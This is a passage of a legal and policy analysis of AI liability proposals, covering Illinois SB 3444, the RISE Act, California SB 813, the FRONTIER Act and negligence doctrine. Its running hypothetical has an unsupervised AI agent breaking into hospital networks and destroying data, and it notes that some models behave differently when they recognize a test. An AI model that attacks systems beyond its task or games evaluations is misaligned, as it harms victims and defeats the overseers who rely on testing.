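A developer could skip both the protocol and the report if it "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way. That might be sensible for a minor update. But developers often learn about new abilities from testing, so a company that skips the tests may not foresee a difference it would have found by running them.

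A developer with a broadly similar protocol can also qualify by either of two alternative routes:

- It accepts as binding the EU's safety and security rules for developers of general-purpose models. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act provides for these rules, which take the form of codes of practice.
- It makes an agreement with a US federal agency that gives the agency access to its frontier models for research and evaluation, including assessments of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The agreement must let the government release information about evaluations of models that are already public. The developer must certify to the state attorney general that it has such an agreement.

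A developer that takes either route counts as having met the bill's conditions, even though it could agree to be bound by requirements without obeying them, or give an agency access to a model without acting on what the agency finds. Read literally, the bill could therefore protect a developer that had broken its own protocol. Under a separate clause, complying with another state's "substantially similar" law also counts, so obeying California's SB 53 might be enough for immunity in Illinois.

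Protection under SB 3444 therefore depends on following the protocol only for developers that take the ordinary route, and only until release day.

### The bill applied to the hospitals

The attack on the hospitals meets the definition of critical harm, assuming the destroyed data and equipment both count as property. The damages the hospitals could recover would then depend on how the developer had behaved.

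| What the developer did | Ordinary negligence law | SB 3444 |
|---|---|---|
| Ran every promised test, using the best methods available | Probably owes nothing | Owes nothing |
| Ran every promised test, but designed the tests carelessly | Owes up to $2 billion | Owes nothing, unless the carelessness amounted to recklessness |
| Skipped promised tests that would have revealed the danger | Owes up to $2 billion | Owes up to $2 billion, unless it used an alternative route and was not reckless |
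| Knew the model was likely to attack networks and released it anyway | Owes up to $2 billion, and perhaps punitive damages | The same |

The bill matters most in the second row. Suppose other developers test their models on tasks that last several days, but this one stops after an hour because nobody there has thought hard about longer tasks. It still follows its protocol exactly, since the protocol promises only "cyberattack testing". A jury could easily find that careless. But recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and this developer never thought about the risk, so under the bill the hospitals would bear the loss.

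SB 3444 is less helpful to the engineer who wrote the memo. If managers read the memo and released the model anyway, it becomes evidence that they knew the risk, which the hospitals need to prove recklessness. A developer that had looked less carefully would be safer in court. The bill protects developers that publish general descriptions of their safety work, but it does little for those that record specific, alarming findings, the kind a regulator would most want to see.

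The bill would not give developers much certainty either. It doesn't specify who has to prove recklessness or adherence to the protocol, so the parties would have to litigate that. Illinois also can't change the law of other states. A hospital chain that suffered most of its damage in Ohio would probably sue there and argue that Ohio law applies. Only Congress could give developers a uniform national rule.

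### How OpenAI changed its position

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026. Its spokesperson argued that the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, which its head of state and local government relations called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

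Munis also interviewed two law professors. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for very little. Anat Lior of Drexel University objected to the requirement of intent or recklessness. She said that liability for highly dangerous activities typically doesn't depend on the defendant's state of mind. She was describing strict liability, which courts may not apply to AI. Weil's objection holds even under ordinary negligence law, so it is harder to answer.

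The bill also faced political opposition. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported a competing bill, said 90% of Illinois residents in his group's poll opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll probably overstates the opposition, because the group had a stake in the issue and asked about an "exemption". But the sponsor was also retreating. PPC Land relayed an email in which Cunningham called it "highly unlikely" that a final bill would give AI developers sweeping relief.

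In May, Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in writing that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* published her explanation that OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and had said nothing about liability. That explanation is difficult to accept, because the bill imposes no general duty to write a protocol and a developer writes one only to qualify for immunity. Without the liability provision, almost nothing would have been left to support. Transformer also reported that the sponsor had described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

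The bill then stalled. The Senate extended its deadline several times and sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22, with no vote listed in the legislature's record (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. Zimmermann (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed SB 315 instead.

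On June 2, OpenAI set out its new position in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal legislation. Developers would remain answerable for severe harms, and the law would offer them no "blanket safe harbors". OpenAI still wanted a single national standard, so it asked Congress to require safety frameworks, incident reports and annual independent audits, and to override state laws that regulate the same frontier risks. OpenAI now treats a national standard and protection from lawsuits as separate questions, which weakens the claim that developers need one to get the other.

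Because of the word "blanket", OpenAI's new position doesn't clearly rule out a narrower safe harbor. SB 3444 came with conditions, so its supporters could have denied that it was a blanket safe harbor. Lummis used the same word when she introduced the RISE Act, saying that it "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI", although the bill's official purpose is "to establish immunity from civil liability for certain artificial intelligence developers".

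### The RISE Act's narrower trade

The RISE Act would protect developers in far fewer situations. A developer would be immune only for errors its product made while a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, was using it to serve a client. The professional must hold a license, owe clients a duty of care and exercise independent judgment when using the tool. VentureBeat (2025) called the act the first stand-alone bill to combine a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how a model was trained and instructed.

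Before deploying the product, the developer would have to publish two documents and keep them current:

- A model card, which describes the training data, test methods and results, intended uses, limitations and safeguards. It must be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's industry peers.
- A model specification, which contains the instructions that shape the product's behavior. These include the system prompt (hidden instructions that the model receives before a user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance given to people who rate the model's answers.

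The developer would also have to give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations and the ways it fails. It could redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and would have to justify each redaction in writing. These disclosure rules are much stricter than those in SB 3444.

The RISE Act would give the developer 30 days to update the documents after releasing a new version or discovering a significant new kind of failure. If the developer missed the deadline, it would lose immunity only for later harm that the delay caused. The immunity would not cover reckless or willful misconduct. The Act would override state law, but not claims for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

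The bill rewards honest disclosure with immunity. It does not require the model to behave as its specification describes, or the safeguards on the model card to be good. The card only has to match what competitors publish, so one with little detail would be enough if competitors' cards were no more detailed.

The RISE Act would probably not affect the hospitals' claim. The customer left the agent unsupervised, which is hard to reconcile with exercising professional judgment, and breaking into a network may not be an "error" as the bill defines it. Suppose instead that a doctor at one of the hospitals asks the model for a drug dose, the answer is wrong, and a patient is injured. The developer would be immune if it had published the required documents and had not been reckless. The patient could still sue the doctor for malpractice.

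That is an advantage over SB 3444. The doctor chose the tool, could have checked the answer, and probably carries insurance. US courts have long applied a similar idea to prescription drugs, whose makers can usually satisfy their duty to warn patients by warning the prescribing doctor. But the RISE Act would go further, because it would also block a claim that the developer had designed the product badly. If the doctor checked the dose as carefully as a good doctor would and still missed the mistake, the patient might recover nothing from anyone.

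Congress has shown little interest in the bill. A legislative tracker, AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), lists no cosponsors for it and no action after it was introduced in June 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### Cybersecurity laws as a precedent

Supporters of these bills can point to existing laws that limit private claims against companies with a documented program. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives a company an affirmative defense to tort claims that inadequate security led to a data breach. The company must have created, maintained and complied with a written cybersecurity program. The program must "reasonably conform" to a recognized outside standard, such as the Cybersecurity Framework of the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or the security rules for health data.

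Several states followed Ohio, though they chose different rewards.

| State and year | What a qualifying program does | Can victims lose compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Gives a defense to tort claims over a breach | Yes |
| Utah, 2021 | Gives a similar defense, unless the company knew of the threat and failed to act in time | Yes |
| Connecticut, 2021 | Bars punitive damages, unless the company was grossly negligent or worse | No |
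| Iowa, 2023 | Gives a defense to tort claims over a breach | Yes |
| Texas, 2025 | Bars punitive damages against businesses with fewer than 250 employees | No |

Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, vetoed a broader shield in 2024, partly because he thought it would encourage companies to do the minimum.

There is little public evidence that companies use the Ohio defense. Few, if any, published decisions have depended on it, but many data breach cases end before a court considers the company's security in detail, and the defense may still help companies negotiate smaller settlements. A company that relies on it must also prove that it complied with its own program, which means opening its security records to the people suing it. After eight years, supporters of giving AI developers credit for their programs can't point to a body of cases in which judges used this defense to separate good programs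 from bad ones.

The Ohio law differs from SB 3444 in two ways. An Ohio company's program must meet a standard that somebody else wrote, whereas SB 3444 would let a developer write its own. The Ohio law also protects companies that criminals have attacked, while SB 3444 would protect the company whose product carried out the attack. If the model had stolen patient records as well as destroying data, patients might have sued the hospitals, and the hospitals could have used the Ohio defense.

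### Credit in the Texas, Colorado and EU laws

Existing AI laws that give credit for safety work do so mainly when the government brings the case. The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans a short list of intentional misuses, such as developing an AI system to encourage self-harm. Only the attorney general can enforce it. A company can avoid liability if it discovers its own violation through testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave. It can also avoid liability if it finds the violation in an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk framework for generative AI or a comparable one. This protects frankness more directly than SB 3444 would, because the company benefits from having found the problem. It also doesn't require any injured person to give up a claim under the act.

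Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in important decisions, such as hiring and lending. If the attorney general sued a developer that had met the act's documentation duties, the court would presume the developer had taken reasonable care unless the state proved otherwise. Legislators postponed the act, and xAI and the US Justice Department challenged it in court (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, according to Transformer. The original duties had not yet taken effect, so no court tested the presumption.

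Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. When setting the fine, the Commission must take into account any commitments the developer made in a code of practice. The act doesn't specify a discount, but the maximum fine for a developer with €30 billion in turnover is €900 million, so even a modest reduction could be worth far more than the entire fine under the American state laws. The provision resembles the credit in the US sentencing guidelines, and it shows that a government can reward safety commitments generously without limiting victims' claims.

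### Is publication too cheap to earn protection?

Publishing a protocol requires almost no extra work from a large developer, because California already required something similar when Cunningham filed SB 3444. In the hospital example, Illinois would have granted as much as $2 billion in protection for a document the developer had to write anyway.

Supporters can reply that the bill's ordinary route to immunity rewards developers for keeping their promises as well as publishing them. A California developer that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million, while under SB 3444 a developer that breaks its protocol before release could lose an immunity worth $2 billion. The hospitals' lawyers would have good reason to compare the protocol line by line with the company's internal records, and managers would know this when an engineer asked to delay a launch to finish the tests.

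But the same $2 billion would also give developers a strong reason to promise very little. Each specific commitment in the protocol would be another way to lose the immunity, so a careful lawyer would remove as many as possible. Ohio limits this problem by requiring programs to conform to outside standards. A better version of SB 3444 could require developers to comply with the EU's code of practice, not just agree to be bound by it, and to keep complying after release. That would remove the easiest ways to earn protection with paperwork, although a court would still have to decide whether the developer had complied.

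Some supporters might also argue that the public would lose little by giving up these lawsuits. LawAI, a legal research institute, has argued that liability is of limited value against many of the most serious AI risks. Insurers normally price a risk and press their customers to reduce it, but they probably can't model these risks accurately. If so, the threat of a lawsuit may do less to prevent catastrophes than critics of SB 3444 suppose. Yet Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the same institute, called SB 3444 a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Doubts about liability are a reason to add other safeguards, and SB 3444 would have added almost none.

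Even if lawsuits never made developers more careful, the hospitals would still have lost $2 billion. The largest developers could afford to compensate them. Transformer reported in May 2026 that Anthropic, for example, was raising money at a valuation of $900 billion. Neither predictable rules nor better disclosure justifies making the hospitals bear the loss instead. Connecticut's approach avoids this problem. A developer that kept its published commitments would be protected from punitive damages, the hardest part of a verdict to predict, but would still owe the hospitals for the harm its carelessness caused.

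## The case for protecting only programs that outsiders have verified

If the hospitals sued, a jury would decide years after the attack whether the developer had kept its commitments, relying largely on the developer's own records. People who would protect only verified programs want specialists to judge much of this earlier. An independent verifier would examine the developer's tests and safeguards while the model was in use, and the law would protect the developer only if the verifier was satisfied, not just for publishing a framework.

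Requiring outside verification addresses the biggest weakness of SB 3444, the stalled Illinois immunity bill, which is that it would protect a developer for following its own undemanding protocol. A competent verifier would see that an hour of cyberattack testing reveals little about a model that works for days. A verifier also judges a program before any accident, without the hindsight that may make the accident seem easy to foresee to jurors. Verifiers can also revise their methods in weeks, which is faster than a legislature can change a law.

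The verifier has to be competent, though, with access to what matters and a willingness to fail the company that hired it. Legislators have worked on those conditions since 2025, and in the process they have removed almost all of the legal protection that developers were supposed to get for being verified.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced California's SB 813 on behalf of Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification. Fathom's *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* proposes that a government set safety goals and authorize private expert groups to work out how to measure whether a company has met them. Developers would then choose whether to seek certification. Fathom based the plan on tort law, which covers negligence and other civil wrongs, partly because every state has it. If one state defined reasonable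 care for AI, courts in other states might adopt the same definition.

The first version of California's SB 813 offered certified AI developers a very large reward, an affirmative defense to claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state attorney general would designate verifiers after judging their staff, methods and independence from the AI industry. A verifier would certify that a developer had used "heightened care" and followed best practices.

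The certificate had to be in force when the injury happened, an improvement on SB 3444, under which the developer's duty to follow its protocol ended on release day. But the shield was wider in other respects. It covered recklessness, which SB 3444 did not, and the committee read it as protecting customers as well as developers. If the model had a valid certificate on the day of the attack, the hospitals could recover nothing from either a reckless developer or the customer who left the model unattended.

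The committee gave its own example, in which a company notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the software's developer. The attorney general could cancel the verifier's designation, but that would not compensate anyone.

The committee also expected that verifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients. Fathom itself hoped to become a verifier and thought only a handful of organizations would qualify.

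McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the resulting rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care. Hospitals could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, so it gave developers very little protection. Expert testimony that competent developers test for days would probably be enough.

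By January 2026 the bill apparently no longer offered even that protection. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no liability protection among the bill's provisions. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the bill from the start, now objected that it "lacks clear incentives".

A later draft came closer to explaining why a developer should earn credit for doing what the law already requires. It would have created two standards, one for complying with state law and an "advanced" one for systems that substantially exceeded its requirements. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) records amendments to that draft, including a new clause on how courts should treat audits. The bill kept that clause but dropped the two standards.

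| Version of SB 813 | Who approves verifiers | Effect on an injured person's claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Certification defeats the claim, unless the misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | The court presumes reasonable care until it sees contrary evidence |
| January 2026 | A new state commission | None listed |
| Signed September 9, 2026 | Government Operations Agency | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case |

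The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for verifiers, and nobody is required to hire one. The audits it defines check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. The act doesn't create a certificate that a model is safe.

The clause on lawsuits probably changes little, since a court could usually have considered a competent audit anyway. It also refers to the fact that somebody performed an audit, whatever the result, so either the developer or the hospitals could show the jury the report, depending on whom it favored. A developer that volunteers for an audit therefore gets no dependable protection and may be paying for evidence against itself, though it might still want the audit to reassure customers or insurers.

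Fathom is still considering stronger rewards. Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* lists "legal certainty and tort protection" among the possible incentives. A Fathom director told Ohio legislators that House Bill 628 might give verified products certain legal presumptions in court, according to Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI*. Fathom reported in 2026 that Connecticut had authorized a pilot program for verifiers and that Virginia was studying them.

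### The FRONTIER Act would make verification compulsory

A legislature that requires verification doesn't need to reward it. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, took that approach in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill he introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026.

A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual audit of whether it had followed its own framework, much like the audits Illinois will require. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also have to retain a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. The process would run as follows:

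1. The developer gives the verifier access to unredacted records, staff and systems.
2. At least every six months, the verifier reports its findings and recommended fixes. It sends the report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to have bad news softened first.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it will do, and the verifier then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that is adequate.
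4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes the verifier's opinion. It also publishes a redacted copy of the report.

The verifier's job continues between reports. If it decides that new information invalidates an earlier favorable finding, it must report that within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. In the hospital example, a verifier that learned in the sixth month that the model could break into networks would have to act, even though the developer had released the model long before.

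### A test that a careless developer could pass

The verifier would assess whether the developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of each.

Asking whether a model's benefits outweigh its expected harm is different from asking whether the developer took reasonable care. Suppose a model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 billion attack. The benefits easily outweigh the expected loss of $20 million. But if longer testing would cost $1 million and cut the chance of an attack to 0.1%, it would reduce the expected loss by $18 million.

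Courts often judge care by comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented, so a developer that skipped the longer testing would look negligent. But its model could pass the federal test with or without that testing, because the benefits are so large. Those benefits would go mainly to the developer and its customers, while the hospitals would bear the loss. Regulators could interpret the test more strictly, but as the test is written, a passing report would be a poor reason to reduce the hospitals' damages, even if the verifier made no mistakes.

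The bill is also less strict than the word "acceptable" suggests. A developer that refused to hire a verifier or give it access could be fined up to $1 million a day, but the bill sets no fine for safeguards that the verifier considers inadequate. Regulations might add one, and the Secretary could intervene if the danger was imminent.

### How a verifier would get and lose its license

An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and how it would keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate. Verifiers would disclose their funding and audit their own staff and leadership for conflicts of interest.

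A verifier would lose its license if it misled the government about its plan, departed from the plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, lost its independence or let its methods become obsolete. It would also lose the license if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels of mitigation. It could keep the license by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

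This gives verifiers a stronger incentive to be strict than anything in the enacted version of SB 813. But it could also make them list every conceivable problem to protect themselves, which would make the important ones harder to find. The threat may also be less credible than it looks. A lax verifier, like a lax developer, might go years without a catastrophe that exposes it. And if only two or three verifiers had licenses, revoking one would leave some of the largest developers without anyone to assess them.

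### No credit for developers, and immunity for verifiers

The FRONTIER Act does not reduce developers' liability. It gives a developer with a favorable report no defense, presumption or safe harbor, and it sets no rule for how a court should treat the report.

The protection goes to the verifiers instead. A licensed verifier would be immune, under federal and state law, from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury that results from the verifier's willful misconduct, and the victim would have to prove that by clear and convincing evidence. The hospitals in the example lost data and equipment, so they could not sue the verifier even if it had knowingly written a false report, although the government could still act against it.

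Without this immunity, a small firm of experts might refuse to assess a model that could cause billions of dollars in damage, and it would certainly struggle to buy insurance. But immunity also removes one of a verifier's main reasons to be careful, and it fits poorly with how supporters describe the scheme. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, which welcomed the bill, called for verifiers "who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Under this bill, a verifier could lose its license over those outcomes, but people who were harmed could rarely sue it.

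The combination would be much worse for victims if a state added credit for developers, because the hospitals could then face a developer with a strong defense and a verifier with immunity. The bill probably wouldn't block such a state law. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but a law reducing the damages that verified developers owe would impose no obligation on them. The bill would also preserve general laws that don't target AI developers, so the hospitals' ordinary negligence claim should survive.

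### How much an auditor can establish today

A licensed verifier can only vouch for what it can check. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the first level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess particular systems. At the second, auditors see more confidential information, take less on trust and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

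The third and fourth levels are not yet feasible, and only at the fourth could an auditor rule out that the company had deceived it about something important. If the developer in the example had skipped its tests and written up false results, an auditor working at the first level might well miss the deception. The developer could then receive credit for its program, even though the law should not protect a developer willing to fake its test records.

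Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. They want every audit to state its assumptions and to expire when those no longer hold. A certificate issued at release would be weak evidence about the product eight months later, so any law that rewarded certification would need to make certificates lapse after a significant change to the product.

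They do recommend safe harbors, but for people who carry out safety research and audits in good faith. The protection would depend on following best practices and should avoid leaving a "liability gap". This is narrower than the FRONTIER Act's immunity, and neither reduces what a developer owes.

### A larger role for government

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group known as ARI, doubts that private verifiers are ready to do this work. In ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal from August 2026, the federal government would set minimum standards for safety frameworks and begin by examining every covered developer itself. Private verifiers would take on some of the work only if enough capable ones emerged:

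| Phase | Who examines each risk area |
|---|---|
| One | The government |
| Two | The government, and a verifier that the developer chooses |
| Three | A verifier that the developer chooses, and another that the government assigns |

A risk area might be cyberattacks or biological weapons. The government would keep doing some examinations in every area and phase, so that its staff stayed competent enough to check the verifiers' work. Noticeably different conclusions from two examinations of the same developer would trigger a review.

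ARI would let private verifiers check whether a developer had followed its framework, but only the government would decide whether the framework was good enough. A single certificate would combine these two judgments.

The proposal would give developers no credit for a good result, which would create no "immunity, safe harbor, or presumption against liability." ARI would allow verifiers some protection while the government was examining the same risks, but would reduce it as people came to depend on the verifiers' work. It argues that nothing could be worse for AI safety than a strong market of verifiers who are immune from liability for their own negligence. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers that immunity from the start.

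### Who should pay the verifier?

Under the enacted SB 813, a developer may pay its verifier at market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act likewise bars payment that depends on the result of its annual compliance audits, and it leaves the detailed conflict-of-interest rules for licensed verifiers to regulators. The developer picks the firm in both cases, so a verifier can follow the payment rule and still know that it may lose next year's contract if its report is harsh.

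A randomized trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, shows how badly this arrangement can work. The state required many factories to have their pollution audited every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

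At those factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of the sites. In the second year, the auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining factories kept the old system.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. The new system made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The factories' pollution also fell by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

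This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can determine whether an audit is reliable. It doesn't show that central payment alone would be enough, because the researchers tested random assignment, fixed fees, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together. Paying verifiers centrally while still letting developers choose them might achieve much less.

ARI's proposal includes several of the same protections. Developers' fees would pass through a regulator-run fund, verifiers would rotate, and the rules would cap the share of a verifier's income that could come from one developer. Anthropic has similarly proposed government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

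The small number of customers makes this harder than it was in Gujarat. If the law covers only five developers and a verifier has no other clients, at least one developer must provide 20% or more of its income, so the verifier could not meet a lower cap. Random assignment is also less effective when there are only three verifiers and each expects to be assigned to the same companies again.

A White House accord with AI companies sets a deadline of the end of December 2026 for hiring outside auditors, but ARI wrote in August that no healthy market of independent verifiers existed.

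Having the government assign verifiers would help only if the government were itself independent. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce appoint the official who licenses verifiers, and it gives that official no fixed term. The Secretary could therefore pressure the official to help one developer or punish another. This worry is plausible because ARI claims that the Trump administration already regularly prevents the release of frontier models on unspecified criteria. Choosing verifiers at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, would leave officials less room for favoritism, but ARI's proposal does not require it.

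### Is there a smokestack to measure?

The Gujarat reforms worked partly because somebody could catch a false report. The law set a numerical limit, and an instrument measured the smoke. A second team could return and repeat the measurement, so an auditor had no good explanation for readings that were consistently far too low.

Some facts about an AI developer are nearly as easy to check. A verifier can use computer logs to check whether the developer ran a promised test and on which version of the model. It can rerun a random sample of tests and compare the scores. It can also check how many hours the developer took to report an incident and who had access to the model weights. The FRONTIER Act would allow something like Gujarat's repeat measurements, because the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings.

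It is much harder to check whether the tests were good enough. A model's score depends on the instructions, tools and time that the tester gives it, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. Even an accurate score doesn't measure how likely an attack is once millions of people are using the model. The FRONTIER Act also requires an estimate of the model's future benefits, which is even harder to make. Two honest experts could reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence. A verifier that went easy on a client could therefore present its report as a reasonable professional opinion, and a second team would struggle to prove otherwise.

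The case for verified credit is therefore strongest where a verifier checks conduct. If a verifier had confirmed from logs and repeated tests that a developer kept its promises, the developer could fairly receive a smaller penalty or protection from punitive damages, since both depend heavily on how it behaved. The hospitals' claim for compensation would usually depend on whether the testing was adequate. A verifier's approval is hardest to check on that question, and the hospitals would bear the loss if the approval was wrong.

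## The case for treating a safety program as evidence and nothing more

Verifiers are least reliable when judging whether a developer's tests were good enough, and that question is the one most likely to decide the hospitals' claim. People who would treat a safety program purely as evidence want a court to answer it with no presumption on either side. They see no need for a special rule, because negligence law already lets a careful developer show a jury its tests, its safeguards and any outside audit. If the jury finds that the developer took reasonable care, the hospitals recover nothing.

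The hospitals also carry the burden of proof. A judge can end the case before trial if no reasonable jury could find the developer careless, so a developer with thorough records may never face a jury. Reaching that ruling can still cost millions of dollars, much of it for discovery, when each side must hand over relevant documents.

### Following the industry, or the law, is not a defense

In March 1928, two tugs each lost a coal barge in a gale off the New Jersey coast. Neither tug had a working radio. Other tugs nearby had radios, heard the forecast and took shelter. Tug companies didn't generally supply radios at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) the Second Circuit held the tugs' owner liable anyway. Judge Learned Hand accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must ultimately decide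 what care requires.

By the same reasoning, a developer that stopped its cyberattack tests after an hour could not win merely by showing that its rivals did the same. If its rivals tested for days, the hospitals would have strong evidence against the developer, because longer tests were evidently practical.

Courts treat compliance with a statute much the same way. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarizes the common law in its Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under Section 16 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts on physical and emotional harm, compliance with a relevant statute is evidence of care, but a jury may still decide that the defendant should have taken further precautions. Section 4 of the volume on products liability has a matching rule for product designs and warnings. Compliance isn't conclusive because safety statutes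 usually set a minimum and legislators can't foresee every danger.

The weight compliance deserves depends on what the statute requires. If an agency has studied a hazard and set a specific limit, meeting that limit is good evidence of care. California, New York and Illinois mostly require a developer to describe its own approach and follow it, so a jury would learn little from compliance about whether the approach was any good.

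Violating a safety statute usually hurts a defendant more than complying with it helps. Under section 14 of the same Restatement, an unexcused violation is negligence in itself if the statute was meant to prevent the type of accident that occurred and to protect people like the victim. The hospitals would argue that a developer violated such a statute when it broke its own framework. The developer would answer that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general, and that a standard the company wrote for itself is a poor substitute for one that legislators chose. Courts have not yet settled the question.

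Without such a statute, most courts let a jury hear that a company broke its internal rules but don't treat the breach as automatic proof of negligence, because a company may hold itself to a higher standard than the law requires. Virginia's courts go further and generally refuse to let private rules set the standard of care. This protects companies that set ambitious rules for themselves, but it also deprives plaintiffs of useful evidence.

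### When federal approval blocks the claim

Compliance can defeat a victim's claim if Congress has overridden state law. In 1996, a balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during heart treatment. He and his wife sued the manufacturer, Medtronic, under New York law. The Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale, and a federal statute bars states from imposing safety requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to the federal requirements. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that a jury verdict against an approved design would amount to such a requirement, so the claims failed.

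Medtronic got that protection because a government agency had examined the particular device and judged it reasonably safe and effective. The Court noted that the agency spent an average of 1,200 hours on each such application. The Court also left patients free to sue under state law if a manufacturer had violated the federal requirements. Congress has set up no comparable approval process for frontier AI models, so a developer that cited *Riegel* would have no such approval to rely on. The three state framework laws also expressly preserve other claims.

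### The factors in California's SB 1047

California legislators tried to write the evidence-only approach into an AI statute. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm. An earlier draft had required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and the change brought the duty closer to the ordinary negligence standard.

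The final bill listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, and called them "relevant but not conclusive":

- the quality of its safety and security protocol;
- how faithfully it had implemented and followed the protocol;
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers of comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risks.

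Under SB 3444, the Illinois immunity bill, a developer would have gained by promising little and doing it. SB 1047 would have removed most of that advantage, because a weak protocol would have counted against the developer even if the developer had followed it completely. In the hospital example, a court could have credited the developer for running every promised test and still found it careless for promising only an hour of testing.

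The four factors applied to the bill's own duty, which the attorney general would have enforced. The hospitals would still have sued under ordinary negligence law, which already allowed courts to consider all four. The list would therefore have changed little for them directly, though other judges might have used it as a guide to what to look for.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in risky settings, and worried that it would give the public false confidence. SB 53 replaced it a year later, keeping the idea of a published protocol but dropping the general duty of care and the list of factors. The approach survives in California mainly in SB 813's audit clause, which uses very similar wording.

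### What the Raine family does with OpenAI's documents

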